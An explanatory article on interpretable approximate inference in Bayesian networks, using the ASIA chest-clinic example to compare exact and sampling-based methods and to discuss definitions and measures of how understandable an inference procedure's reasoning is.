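# Interpretable approximate inference in machine learning

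## Approximate inference and a worked example

Approximate inference is a family of methods in statistics and machine learning for estimating what a probabilistic model implies about an unknown quantity when the exact calculation would take too much computation. A medical model, for instance, might link diseases to risk factors and test results. The *evidence* is the set of variables a doctor has observed, the *target* is the variable whose probability she wants, and the *posterior* is the probability the model assigns to the target given the evidence. The approximation error is the difference between an approximate method's estimate and the posterior that an exact method would compute.

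Interpretable approximate inference also requires that a person be able to follow how the method got from the evidence to the answer, ideally well enough to notice when it has gone wrong. Statisticians raised this concern early. In 1988 Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter presented an exact method for medical and other expert systems to the Royal Statistical Society. In the published *Discussion of the Paper by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter*, Frank Critchley warned that such a system can turn any input, however unreliable, into an apparently precise output. He doubted that a naive user would argue when "0.78653 flashes up."

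### From Bayes' rule to Bayesian networks

Bayes' rule turns a probability around. Medical studies tend to report how often a disease produces a finding, while a doctor wants to know how likely the disease is given the finding:

P(disease | finding) = P(finding | disease) × P(disease) / P(finding)

The vertical bar means "given". P(disease) is the prior, the probability before any evidence, and the denominator is the total probability of the finding, summed over every situation that could have produced it. Most of the computation goes into that sum. If a patient can have any combination of n diseases, it has 2ⁿ terms.

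According to van der Gaag and Renooij's *Probabilistic Reasoning with Bayesian Networks* (2025), the diagnostic programs of the 1960s got round this by assuming that each patient has exactly one disease and that findings are independent of one another once the disease is known. The programs did well on small problems but poorly on larger ones, where the assumptions were often badly wrong. Rule-based systems of the 1970s such as MYCIN, which helped physicians diagnose bacterial infections, instead used "certainty factors", whose arithmetic does not obey the laws of probability.

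Bayesian networks, which arrived in the mid-1980s, keep the laws of probability and drop the blanket assumptions. A Bayesian network is a graph in which arrows run to each variable from its direct causes (its "parents"), and following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete scenario is the product of the matching entries, one from each table. The name comes from the direction of the reasoning, which runs in reverse, starting from symptoms, as Lauritzen explains in *Expert Systems and Local Computation*.

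### The chest clinic

The standard small example is the ASIA network, which Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988) introduced in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures* for a fictitious chest clinic. A patient with shortness of breath (dyspnoea) may have tuberculosis, lung cancer, bronchitis, several of these or none. A recent visit to Asia makes tuberculosis more likely, and smoking makes both lung cancer and bronchitis more likely. A chest X-ray can show tuberculosis or lung cancer but cannot distinguish between them. The network has eight yes/no variables, one of which ("either") records whether the patient has tuberculosis, lung cancer or both.

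| Variable | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Visit to Asia | 1% |
| Smoker | 50% |
| Tuberculosis | 5% after a visit to Asia, 1% otherwise |
| Lung cancer | 10% for smokers, 1% for non-smokers |
| Bronchitis | 60% for smokers, 30% for non-smokers |
| Either | 100% with tuberculosis or lung cancer, 0% with neither |
| Abnormal X-ray | 98% if "either" is yes, 5% if no |
| Dyspnoea | 90% with bronchitis and "either"; 80% with bronchitis only; 70% with "either" only; 10% with neither |

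*Graphical Independence Networks with the gRain Package for R* (Højsgaard, 2012) gives these values from the original paper. The *Asia* example program for MultiBUGS, a statistical sampling package, uses the same values, except that it takes the visit to Asia as given and so needs no probability for it. Fourteen numbers and one logical rule replace the 255 numbers that an unstructured table over eight yes/no variables would require.

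Suppose the X-ray is abnormal and we want the probability of lung cancer, with six other variables unobserved. We can multiply out the probability of every scenario, 64 with cancer and 64 without, then divide the total for the cancer scenarios by the total for all 128. This is tedious by hand but easy for a computer. With thirty unobserved variables, however, each group would have over a billion scenarios.

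### Variable elimination

Variable elimination reaches the same answer by summing out one variable at a time, so that each sum touches only the tables in which that variable appears. For the abnormal X-ray it goes like this:

1. Nobody has observed dyspnoea, and its probabilities add up to 1 whatever the other variables are, so it drops out. Bronchitis then drops out for the same reason.
2. Summing over the visit to Asia gives the overall probability of tuberculosis: 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0104.
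3. Summing over smoking gives the prior for lung cancer: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055, or 5.5%.
4. Summing over tuberculosis and "either" gives the chance of an abnormal X-ray. With lung cancer it is 0.98. Without, it is 0.0104 × 0.98 + 0.9896 × 0.05 = 0.0597.
5. Bayes' rule finishes the job: 0.055 × 0.98 = 0.0539 for cancer, 0.945 × 0.0597 = 0.0564 against, and 0.0539 / (0.0539 + 0.0564) = 48.9%.

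The order of the sums affects how large the tables get. Højsgaard points out that removing tuberculosis before the visit to Asia requires a new table over three variables (the visit, lung cancer and "either"), whereas removing the visit first only modifies an existing table. This makes little difference in ASIA, but in a network with hundreds of variables a poor order can require a table too large to store, and in some networks every order does.

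*Treewidth* measures how bad even the best order is. To find it, we first link every pair of variables that share a child and ignore the directions of the arrows. We then add links until every loop of four or more variables has a link across it. Treewidth is the size of the largest group of variables that are all linked to one another, minus one, when the added links are chosen to make that group as small as possible. After the first step, ASIA needs only one more link, between lung cancer and bronchitis, to cut across the loop of smoking, lung cancer, "either" and bronchitis. Its largest group then has three variables, so its treewidth is two.

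Whatever the order, variable elimination must at some point combine tables over a group at least that large. If each variable has k possible values and the treewidth is w, removing each variable takes of the order of k^(w+1) operations. The total number of operations therefore grows in proportion to the number of variables but exponentially with treewidth. A chain of ten thousand yes/no variables has treewidth 1 and is easy to handle. A 100 by 100 square grid has the same number of variables but a treewidth of 100, so it needs a table with about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries.

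A cleverer exact method probably could not avoid this in general. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. He showed how to turn a logical formula into a network. Coin flips represent the formula's true-or-false variables, and deterministic nodes much like ASIA's "either" combine them. The last node is true with probability above zero exactly when some assignment of the variables makes the formula true, so a fast exact method for networks would also be a fast way to check whether such an assignment exists, which is a notoriously hard problem in logic.

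Approximate inference is also hard in the worst case. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that it is NP-hard to approximate a posterior probability to within any fixed error smaller than one half. Always answering 50% is never off by more than one half, so if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as is usually assumed, no fast method can guarantee a smaller fixed error on every network. The difficulty comes from conditioning on evidence. Without evidence, one can estimate a probability by simulating the network many times and counting how often the event occurs. Approximations can still work well on the networks people actually build, but good results on one network don't guarantee good results on another.

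### Explaining away

ASIA is small enough to solve exactly, so approximations can be checked against its exact answers, which contain a pattern that simple approximations tend to miss. The table splits the patients by which of the two X-ray-visible diseases they have. The last column is the second column multiplied by the third, divided by the total, 0.1103.

| Case | Before the X-ray | Chance of an abnormal X-ray | After an abnormal X-ray |
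|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer only | 5.44% | 98% | 48.4% |
| Neither disease | 93.52% | 5% | 42.4% |
| Tuberculosis only | 0.98% | 98% | 8.7% |
| Both | 0.06% | 98% | 0.5% |

If a further test rules out tuberculosis, it eliminates the last two rows. Lung cancer then has 48.4 of the remaining 90.8 points, or 53.3%. If the test confirms tuberculosis instead, only the last two rows remain, and lung cancer has 0.51 of 9.24 points, or 5.5%, the same as before the X-ray.

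This is *explaining away*, in which confirming one cause of an observation lowers the probability of another. In ASIA, tuberculosis fully accounts for the abnormal X-ray, so once tuberculosis is confirmed, the X-ray has no bearing on cancer. Before the X-ray, the two diseases are independent in this model. *BayesL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2025) states the general rule for any Bayesian network that two causes of a common effect can influence each other through that effect only after someone observes the effect or something downstream of it.

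Observing one variable can also change the probability of another that it does not cause. Bronchitis has no arrow to lung cancer, but patients with bronchitis are more likely to smoke, so their probability of lung cancer is 7%, against 5.5% overall, calculated from Højsgaard's figures. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2014) extends this reasoning from lung cancer to an abnormal X-ray, to show why bronchitis counts as a weak explanation of the X-ray result even though it does not cause it.

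Such shifts are easier to combine in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), because the contributions of pieces of evidence that are independent given the target add on this scale. The log-odds of lung cancer start at −2.84. An abnormal X-ray adds about 2.8, and learning that the patient smokes adds about 0.65. A smoker with an abnormal X-ray therefore has log-odds near 0.6, a probability of about 65%, which matches the full calculation.

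The effect of tuberculosis, however, depends on the X-ray. Before the X-ray, confirming tuberculosis or ruling it out does not change the log-odds of lung cancer. After an abnormal X-ray, ruling it out adds 0.18 and confirming it subtracts 2.8. A scoring sheet with a fixed number of points for each finding cannot reproduce this. One remedy is to score the interacting findings together. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (Sevilla, 2021) treats the abnormal X-ray and the absence of tuberculosis as a single argument for lung cancer and gives it a strength of 2.98, which matches the exact shift in log-odds.

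### Ways of approximating, and the trade-off with transparency

Comparing whole distributions requires a different measure. The *KL divergence* of a distribution q from a distribution p is the sum, over all cases, of p × ln(p/q). It is zero when the two are equal, and swapping p and q can change its value. Let p be the last column of the table above, and let q be an approximation that assigns zero probability to having both diseases, which is true of 0.5% of patients, and scales up the other rows so that they sum to 1. The formula as written gives an infinite divergence, because q rules out a case that can happen. With p and q swapped, the divergence is about 0.005, which is close to perfect. A method that minimises one version will therefore make different mistakes from one that minimises the other.

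In the 1988 discussion, F. P. Kelly noted that Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's exact method is feasible only while the groups of linked variables stay small, and asked what to do when they are large. He mentioned two approximate alternatives, random simulation and repeated local updates around the loops of the network. Both have since grown into large families of methods.

*Sampling* methods generate random scenarios from the model and estimate the posterior from how often the target occurs among those that fit the evidence. Markov chain Monte Carlo does this by repeatedly altering one scenario. *Variational* methods take a simpler kind of distribution and adjust it to make its KL divergence from the posterior as small as they can. *Message-passing* methods, of which belief propagation is the best known, pass small summaries between neighbouring parts of the network until the summaries stop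 changing. They are exact when the network has no loops. *Heuristic* methods replace part of the calculation with a rule of thumb. For the chest clinic, one such rule is to ignore tuberculosis. The omission is easy to see, and it puts the probability of lung cancer after an abnormal X-ray at 53.3%, which is 4.4 percentage points too high.

That last example is fast, readable and not far off, but it works because tuberculosis is rare, and it fails badly for a patient who has it. Jaime Sevilla, a researcher at the University of Aberdeen, described the general problem in a 2021 blog post, *Trying to approximate Statistical Models as Scoring Tables*. He wrote that variable elimination is transparent but inefficient, while belief propagation and Markov chain Monte Carlo are efficient but opaque. Nobody had a method that was both transparent and efficient, even though people seem to do approximate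 probabilistic reasoning tolerably well in many circumstances.

Variable elimination may be less transparent than this suggests. On ASIA, each intermediate number has a plain meaning (0.0104 is the share of patients with tuberculosis), and a careful reader can check all five steps. At a treewidth of 20, the same procedure has to combine tables over 21 yes/no variables, which means about two million entries, too many for anyone to read, so it becomes hard to follow as well as slow. A readable graph is not enough to make a model interpretable either, since Nicoletti and colleagues still count understanding and validating a given Bayesian network as a central challenge.

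Sevilla saw a need for a way to divide the reasoning from evidence to conclusion into separate arguments that a person can consider one at a time, and for a measure of how strongly each argument supports or opposes the conclusion. He acknowledged that the project might not prove useful, because lessons from Bayesian networks, whose variables have clear meanings by design, might not carry over to messier systems.

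## What it means for an inference procedure to be interpretable

All of ASIA's tables fit on half a page, and a doctor could check each number against her own experience. That makes the model interpretable, but a calculation that uses an interpretable model may still be impossible to follow. Suppose each variable in a 100 by 100 grid depends only on its neighbours to the left and above. No table then holds more than four probabilities, but variable elimination has to build the enormous table described earlier.

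Lipton (2016) suggested in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that being able to follow a model might mean two things, one to do with the model's size and the other with the computation behind a single prediction. A decision tree, for example, can have thousands of branches even though any single prediction follows one short path. Bayesian networks tend to have small probability tables but long computations. Sevilla observed in *Trying to approximate Statistical Models as Scoring Tables* that nobody has concepts for how a network processes evidence that are as clear as the meanings of its variables.

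### Explaining the model, the evidence or the reasoning

In *A Review of Explanation Methods for Bayesian Networks*, Lacave and Díez (2002) sorted explanations by whether they explain the model, the evidence or the reasoning.

An explanation of the model presents the knowledge in the network without reference to any particular patient. An example from the ASIA network is "Smoking raises the probability of lung cancer from 1% to 10%." Experts use such explanations to find incorrect probabilities while they build a network, and students use them to learn the subject.

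An explanation of the evidence is closer to a diagnosis. It gives the unobserved variables values that would account for what the doctor has seen. The usual choice is the most probable explanation, which is the most likely assignment of values to all the unobserved variables. For an abnormal X-ray in ASIA, this is a smoker with lung cancer, bronchitis and shortness of breath who has no tuberculosis and has not been to Asia. The probability of this whole scenario is only 23.5%. It includes lung cancer, although the probability of lung cancer given the X-ray is only 48.9%, and bronchitis, which has no effect on the X-ray. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* criticises complete assignments for this kind of clutter, and also criticises reporting each disease separately, because that misses combinations of diseases.

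An explanation of the reasoning shows how the evidence led to the target's probability. For the same X-ray, the explanation might be that only 5.5% of patients have lung cancer. Nearly all of them have an abnormal X-ray, but so do 5% of the much larger group with neither disease, so cancer accounts for only about half of the abnormal X-rays. Lacave and Díez also include explanations of why a program did not reach an expected result and of what it would have concluded from different evidence. For example, a doctor who confused the X-ray's detection rate with the posterior would expect 98% and need to know why the answer is so much lower.

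Making inference interpretable mostly means explaining its reasoning. Lacave and Díez thought this was harder for Bayesian networks than for programs that imitate human experts, because people are less familiar with the laws of probability than with their own rules of thumb.

### Lipton's criteria and Sevilla's

Lipton was writing about models that learn to predict labels from examples, but his three criteria for transparency also apply to inference with some adjustment.

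*Simulatability* requires that a person, given the input and the model, be able to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A person could do this for variable elimination on ASIA, but not for an estimate of the same probability from 10,000 randomly simulated patients, even though each simulated patient takes only a few simple steps. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) similarly notes that a person cannot work through a very large set of rules, however simple each one is. Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but argued that because human cognition is limited, the ambiguity spans only several orders of magnitude. He concluded that no type of model is interpretable by nature, and that a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

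*Decomposability* requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. Lipton warned that such explanations can be fragile. In a linear model, for example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, in ASIA, bronchitis is evidence of lung cancer only because it suggests that the patient smokes. If the doctor knows whether the patient smokes and has no information about shortness of breath, bronchitis doesn't change the probability of lung cancer. A score that always gave bronchitis the same number of points would therefore be easy to understand but wrong for any patient whose smoking status is known.

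*Algorithmic transparency*, in Lipton's sense, concerns the learning algorithm. For a linear model, for example, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* restates the criterion as understanding the procedure that generates the model's output. This version is easier to apply to inference, but it is weak because it only requires that a user can analyse the procedure mathematically. Most published inference methods would meet that requirement. Lipton's version suggests harder questions, such as whether an approximate method will converge and whether a second run would give the same answer.

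Researchers still use these categories. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, applies all three to the models it compares. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure them. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that simulatability has no standard test. Its survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, while an earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from a model's actual output.

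Sevilla had a prototype that turns a network into a table of points, but he said he was unsure what it should achieve. He listed three possible aims. *Accuracy* meant getting close to the results of belief propagation. *Scrutability* meant that users could spot reasoning mistakes he had planted in the network. *Simulability* meant that users could apply the table themselves, so that experts could audit it.

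Simulability does not guarantee scrutability. Suppose someone building ASIA types 0.5% instead of 5% for the chance of an abnormal X-ray in a patient with neither disease. The X-ray now adds 4.2 to the log-odds of lung cancer instead of 2.8, and the posterior jumps from 48.9% to 79%. A doctor with a points table can add up the numbers and get 79% herself without any hint that something is wrong. If the explanation instead includes the claim that one in 200 patients without either disease has an abnormal X-ray, she can dispute that claim.

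### Interpretability as inference equivariance

In 2025 two overlapping groups of researchers proposed a formal definition, in Barbiero, Marra and colleagues' *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025) and Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025). Let m be the function that the program computes, h the user's own way of getting from inputs to an answer, and τ a translation from the program's codes into the user's terms. The program is interpretable to that user if, for every input x,

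τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

*Inference equivariance* means that querying the program and then translating its answer gives the same result as translating the input and then letting the user work out the answer.

For example, a program takes two inputs, the X-ray result (1 if abnormal) and the tuberculosis test (1 if confirmed), and outputs 1 if the exact probability of lung cancer is above 50%. The translation turns an output of 1 into "likely" and 0 into "unlikely". Anna's rule is that cancer is likely if the X-ray is abnormal and the patient does not have tuberculosis. Ben's rule is that cancer is likely whenever the X-ray is abnormal.

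| X-ray, tuberculosis | Exact probability | Program's output, translated | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 53.3% | likely | likely | likely |
| 1, 1 | 5.5% | unlikely | unlikely | likely |
| 0, 0 | 0.1% | unlikely | unlikely | unlikely |
| 0, 1 | 5.5% | unlikely | unlikely | unlikely |

The two routes agree on every row for Anna, so the program is fully interpretable to her. For Ben, they disagree on the second row, where he doesn't account for explaining away. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* would class the program as partially interpretable to him, since it treats interpretability as a matter of degree that depends on the user.

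Both papers admit that checking the definition exhaustively is intractable. With n yes/no inputs the table has 2ⁿ rows, and agreement on some rows doesn't guarantee agreement on the rest. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* gives the example of a 10 by 10 black-and-white image, which it says would need more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. That comparison is wrong, since 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰ and the usual estimate for atoms is around 10⁸⁰, but 10³⁰ rows are still too many to check. Exhaustive checking is awkward even for ASIA, where each of the seven variables other than lung cancer can be "yes", "no" or unobserved. That makes 3⁷ = 2,187 possible inputs, though a few are contradictory. A computer can fill in the program's side of that table instantly, but a person would have to supply the other side.

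As a remedy, the same paper proposes checking only the variables that matter, because the rest add no information about the output once these are known. For lung cancer in ASIA, these are smoking, tuberculosis and "either". If a doctor knows all three, no other variable can change the answer, and at most eight rows need checking. But a doctor usually orders an X-ray because she doesn't know "either", so the shortcut is often unavailable when inference would be most useful.

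The definition also requires only that the user's predictions match the program's output, whether or not that output is correct. Someone who always forgets about tuberculosis will perfectly predict the output of a program that leaves it out. The user doesn't have to reach the answer in the same way as the program, either. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) accept that correct predictions don't show that users understand a model's internal behaviour. They now treat predictability as necessary but insufficient, and add other conditions, including that the model be of a kind the user can reason about.

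### Justifying the answer or describing the algorithm

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation of reasoning should justify the exact posterior or describe what the algorithm did. Here, *faithfulness* means how well an explanation describes the computation that produced the answer.

INSITE, a program that Suermondt and Cooper (1993) tested in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, is designed to justify the result. It explains the change from prior to posterior by showing which findings support the change, which conflict with it, and through which chains of variables they act. Lacave and Díez point out that INSITE works independently of the algorithm that computed the probabilities. This approach is defensible because a doctor wants to know about her patient rather than the software, and because every exact algorithm produces the same posterior, so a sound argument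 for that posterior is equally sound whichever one the computer ran.

Reciting the algorithm's steps may not help a user understand it. In *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems*, written in the late 1980s, Elsaesser criticised the assumption that users will automatically understand a program's actions from an English paraphrase. He pointed out that most expert systems printed the rule they had applied without explaining how it changed the system's certainty.

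Lacave and Díez note that faulty reasoning can lead to a correct answer by accident, so the people testing a system need to check its steps as well as its results. The steps also help them find the bad entry when the answer is wrong. In *A framework to explain Bayesian models*, Sevilla makes a related complaint about LIME and SHAP, two general-purpose tools for explaining predictions. He says they pick out the evidence that matters most but cannot show how information spreads inside a Bayesian network.

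An explanation can justify an answer without describing how it was computed, or describe the computation without justifying the answer. Suppose a program estimates the probability of lung cancer by simulating thousands of random patients, then gives the doctor this explanation: "Of 1,000 patients with an abnormal X-ray, 484 have only lung cancer, 5 have lung cancer and tuberculosis, 87 have only tuberculosis and 424 have neither." This is a good justification of the exact posterior, but it doesn't describe what the program did. Suppose another program leaves tuberculosis out of the calculation and outputs: "The calculation assumed that the patient does not have tuberculosis and gave 53.3%." This accurately describes the computation but does not justify the exact posterior, which is 48.9%.

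For exact inference, the choice between describing the procedure and justifying its answer depends mostly on who the explanation is for. But in approximate inference, the program's answer differs from the exact posterior, so a justification of one can hide a mistake in the other. Justifying the exact posterior can also be slow. According to Lacave and Díez, INSITE's computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network, so it is least practical on the large networks where people resort to approximation. An approximate method therefore first needs a faithful description of its procedure, along with a separate estimate of how far its answer may be from the exact posterior.

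### Approximation error and explanation error

Call the exact posterior p, the procedure's answer a, and the answer that a reader would work out from the explanation e. The *approximation error* is a − p and the *explanation error* is e − a. The reader's total error is their sum:

e − p = (a − p) + (e − a)

The two parts can have opposite signs. Suppose again that a program leaves out tuberculosis, and that it uses a card of log-odds, rounded to whole numbers, to explain its output. The card starts at −3, adds 3 for an abnormal X-ray and adds 1 for a smoker.

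| Patient | Exact posterior | Program | Approximation error | Card | Explanation error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-ray | 48.9% | 53.3% | +4.4 | 50.0% | −3.3 | +1.1 |
| Abnormal X-ray, smoker | 64.6% | 68.5% | +3.9 | 73.1% | +4.6 | +8.5 |

The two errors nearly cancel for the first patient, making the card more accurate than the program it explains, but they add up for the smoker. Someone who tested the card only on the first patient, and only against the exact posterior, would conclude that both the program and the card were excellent. Measuring the two errors separately avoids this mistake. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* makes the similar point that explaining one model with a simpler substitute requires the substitute to match the original and the user to match the substitute.

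An explanation can be unfaithful even when the explanation error is small. If the program's explanation were that 8 of the last 15 patients with such an X-ray had lung cancer, the doctor would work out 53.3%, which is the program's answer. The explanation error would be zero to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, even though the program used no records of past patients.

### The computer's time and the reader's time

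When Sevilla called variable elimination inefficient, he meant that it takes the computer too long. The reader's time is a separate matter, and reducing one can increase the other. A computer can simulate 10,000 patients in a fraction of a second, while a person would need weeks to do it by hand. INSITE, by contrast, uses a lot of computation to save the reader effort.

Sometimes the reader can save time without losing accuracy. If only the X-ray has been observed in ASIA, an explanation of the probability of lung cancer can leave out bronchitis and shortness of breath, just as variable elimination did. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* describes a thermostat with 365 knobs, of which only one works on any given day, and a light that shows which one. The user has to think about only one knob at a time, and the thermostat loses no flexibility.

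Beyond that point, shortening an explanation usually means leaving out something that affects the answer. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-Based Approaches to Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 1990) gives the example of Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house and could have either a cold or an allergy to a cat. The paper's program, QIQ, calculates a 52% probability of a cold and explains it by listing the most likely scenario on each side: a cold without a cat (0.47) and a cat allergy without a cold (0.48). A reader who compared only these two would get 49.5% for the cold and conclude that the allergy was slightly more likely. The missing 0.06 belongs to less likely scenarios, all of which include a cold.

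Leaving scenarios out is harmless only if it removes the same proportion of the probability from both sides. QIQ reduces the error by adding a line for "other less probable scenario(s)", which takes almost no extra effort to read and restores the right conclusion. By default, the program groups scenarios under that line when together they make up less than 15% of their side's probability. Users can lower the threshold to get a longer, more precise explanation.

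The same thing happens with the X-ray. If an explanation lists only patients with lung cancer alone and patients with neither disease, it implies a 53.3% probability of cancer. Adding those with tuberculosis alone removes most of the error, lowering the probability to 48.6%, and adding those with both diseases gives the exact 48.9%. This last group changes the answer by only 0.3 points, so the explanation could reasonably leave it out.

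Probability may not be the best basis for deciding what to cut, though. Henrion and Druzdzel suggest that in medicine an unlikely scenario that ends in death may deserve to be included before a more likely one with less interesting consequences. Among patients with an abnormal X-ray but no lung cancer, about 17% have tuberculosis. A 15% cut-off would keep tuberculosis, but a 20% cut-off would drop it even though it is infectious.

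## Sampling and lists of likely scenarios

An explanation built from scenarios depends on which scenarios the program picks. The program can draw them at random in proportion to their probability, or search for the most probable ones and list them in order. Both methods give a doctor concrete cases to read but stop before covering every scenario. They differ mainly in how much the doctor can learn about the scenarios left out.

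### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling simulates patients and throws away those who do not match the evidence. For the probability of lung cancer given an abnormal X-ray in ASIA, it goes like this:

1. Decide at random whether the patient has visited Asia (1%) and whether she smokes (50%).
2. Work down the arrows, drawing each variable from the row of its table that matches its parents. A smoker gets lung cancer with probability 10%, for example.
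3. Discard the patient if her X-ray is normal.
4. After many patients, report the share of the remaining ones who have lung cancer.

The total probability of an abnormal X-ray is 11.03%, so 1,000 draws leave about 110 usable patients. A proportion p estimated from n independent draws has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.489 × 0.511/110) = 0.048. In about two-thirds of runs, the estimated probability of lung cancer would fall between 44% and 54%. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take about 22,700 draws.

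Getting one usable patient takes about nine simulated ones, and that number rises as the evidence becomes less probable. If the patient is also short of breath, only 71 of the 1,000 simulated patients match. With twenty findings, there may be no matches.

### Likelihood weighting

Likelihood weighting keeps every draw. The program fixes the X-ray as abnormal, draws the other variables as before, and gives each patient a weight equal to the probability of an abnormal X-ray given her other variables. The weight is 0.98 if she has tuberculosis or lung cancer and 0.05 if she has neither. The estimate is the total weight of the patients with lung cancer divided by the total weight of all patients.

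Unequal weights make the draws worth less than the same number of independent draws from the posterior. The usual measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of draws if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one draw has nearly all the weight. Among 1,000 ASIA patients, about 64.8 have at least one of the two diseases and 935.2 have neither. The weights add up to 64.8 × 0.98 + 935.2 × 0.05 = 110.3, and their squares add up to 64.8 × 0.98² + 935.2 × 0.05² = 64.6. The effective sample size is therefore 110.3²/64.6, or about 188. Putting 188 into the formula for the standard error gives 0.036. A more exact calculation, which allows for the weights differing between patients with and without cancer, gives 0.037.

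Likelihood weighting helps more when the evidence comes early in the network. If the only evidence is a visit to Asia, rejection sampling keeps about 10 patients in 1,000, while likelihood weighting keeps all 1,000 at equal weight, because the visit comes first and influences every later draw. The program draws a patient's diseases before it reaches the X-ray, so the X-ray can only change that patient's weight. Adding shortness of breath to the abnormal X-ray cuts the effective sample size from 188 to about 118.

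The method can be slow on large networks. *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (Henrion, 2013), written in the early 1990s, describes its use on QMR-BN, an internal medicine network with 576 diseases and over 4,000 possible findings. An improved version, which adjusted how often it drew each disease as its estimates developed, needed about 40,000 samples for reasonable estimates, which took an average of 94 minutes per case on a Macintosh of the time.

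### Gibbs sampling

Gibbs sampling is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts with a hypothetical patient who has a value for every variable and fits the evidence. It then cycles repeatedly through the unobserved variables, redrawing each one from its probability distribution given the current values of all the others. Each redraw takes little computation because it depends only on the variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents. Under suitable conditions, the share of samples in which the patient has lung cancer approaches the posterior probability.

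ASIA violates those conditions. Suppose the first patient has neither tuberculosis nor lung cancer, so "either" is no. The program cannot switch lung cancer to yes while "either" is no, and it cannot switch "either" to yes while both diseases are absent. Lung cancer therefore stays at no, and its estimated probability is 0%. If the first patient has lung cancer instead, "either" stays at yes, and the estimate settles at 84.8%. The exact answer is 48.9%. Comparing chains with different starting points, a standard convergence check, would reveal this particular failure.

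The remedy is to sum out "either", so that the X-ray depends directly on the two diseases. Summing out the visit to Asia, bronchitis and shortness of breath as well leaves three variables to redraw in each sweep:

1. Smoking: yes with probability 90.9% if the current patient has lung cancer, 47.6% if not.
2. Tuberculosis: yes with probability 1.0% if she has lung cancer, 17.1% if not.
3. Lung cancer, if she does not have tuberculosis: yes with probability 68.5% for a smoker and 16.5% for a non-smoker. If she does have tuberculosis, the X-ray has no bearing on cancer and these fall to 10% and 1%.

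Successive patients resemble each other. After a sweep that ends with lung cancer, the next one ends with it 63.2% of the time, against 35.1% after a sweep that ends without it. The difference, 0.281, is the correlation r between neighbouring sweeps. For a chain like this, N sweeps are equivalent to N(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent draws, so 1,000 sweeps are equivalent to about 561, and the standard error is 0.021. This error is much smaller than for the other two methods, but the calculation leaves out the early sweeps, which depend on the starting patient and are normally discarded. In networks where variables depend strongly on each other, r can be close to 1, and thousands of sweeps may be equivalent to only a few independent draws.

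### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo processes the evidence one piece at a time. For a patient with an abnormal X-ray who is also short of breath, the program might first draw the diseases other than bronchitis for 1,000 simulated patients and weight each patient by the probability of an abnormal X-ray, as in likelihood weighting. It then *resamples*, drawing 1,000 new patients from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so that likely patients get several copies and unlikely ones tend to disappear. The new patients all start with the same weight. The program draws whether each one has bronchitis, weights them by the probability of shortness of breath, and can resample again.

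The amount of computation is roughly proportional to the number of patients times the number of steps. Likelihood weighting multiplies the weights from successive findings, so one patient can end up with almost all of the total weight. Resampling helps when there are many findings, because it keeps the program from continuing to process patients whom the early findings have nearly ruled out.

But copies add no information. After the X-ray, about 576 of the 1,000 resampled patients have tuberculosis or lung cancer, and all of them are copies of about 65 originals. The weights for shortness of breath are fairly even, so the effective sample size calculated from them alone is about 810. A user who saw only that number would badly overestimate how much information the sample contains.

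### What a reader learns from the draws

Every draw is a complete case, such as a smoker with lung cancer, bronchitis and an abnormal X-ray who has not been to Asia. A doctor can judge whether such a patient is plausible without training in probability, and the counts across many draws can help her find mistakes in the model. Among 1,000 unfiltered draws, about 47 patients have an abnormal X-ray and neither disease. With the mistyped false-alarm rate from the earlier example, there would be about 5, and a radiologist might well notice the difference.

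Only the long-run frequencies of the draws bear on the answer, so the sequence of draws should not be read as an argument. Suppose a Gibbs chain is in a state where the patient smokes and does not have cancer. It redraws cancer as yes, then smoking as no, and then cancer as no. These changes do not reflect new evidence about the patient, and another run would produce a different sequence.

A reader also cannot see what the sample has missed. Patients with an abnormal X-ray and both diseases make up 0.056% of all patients, so there is a 57% chance that 1,000 forward draws contain none. The reader could not then tell whether the combination was impossible, rare or missing by chance. This hardly matters in ASIA, because the combination accounts for only 0.5% of abnormal X-rays. But the stuck Gibbs chain missed 42% of the posterior, and every patient it sampled would have looked ordinary.

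### Traces and inference steps that people can read

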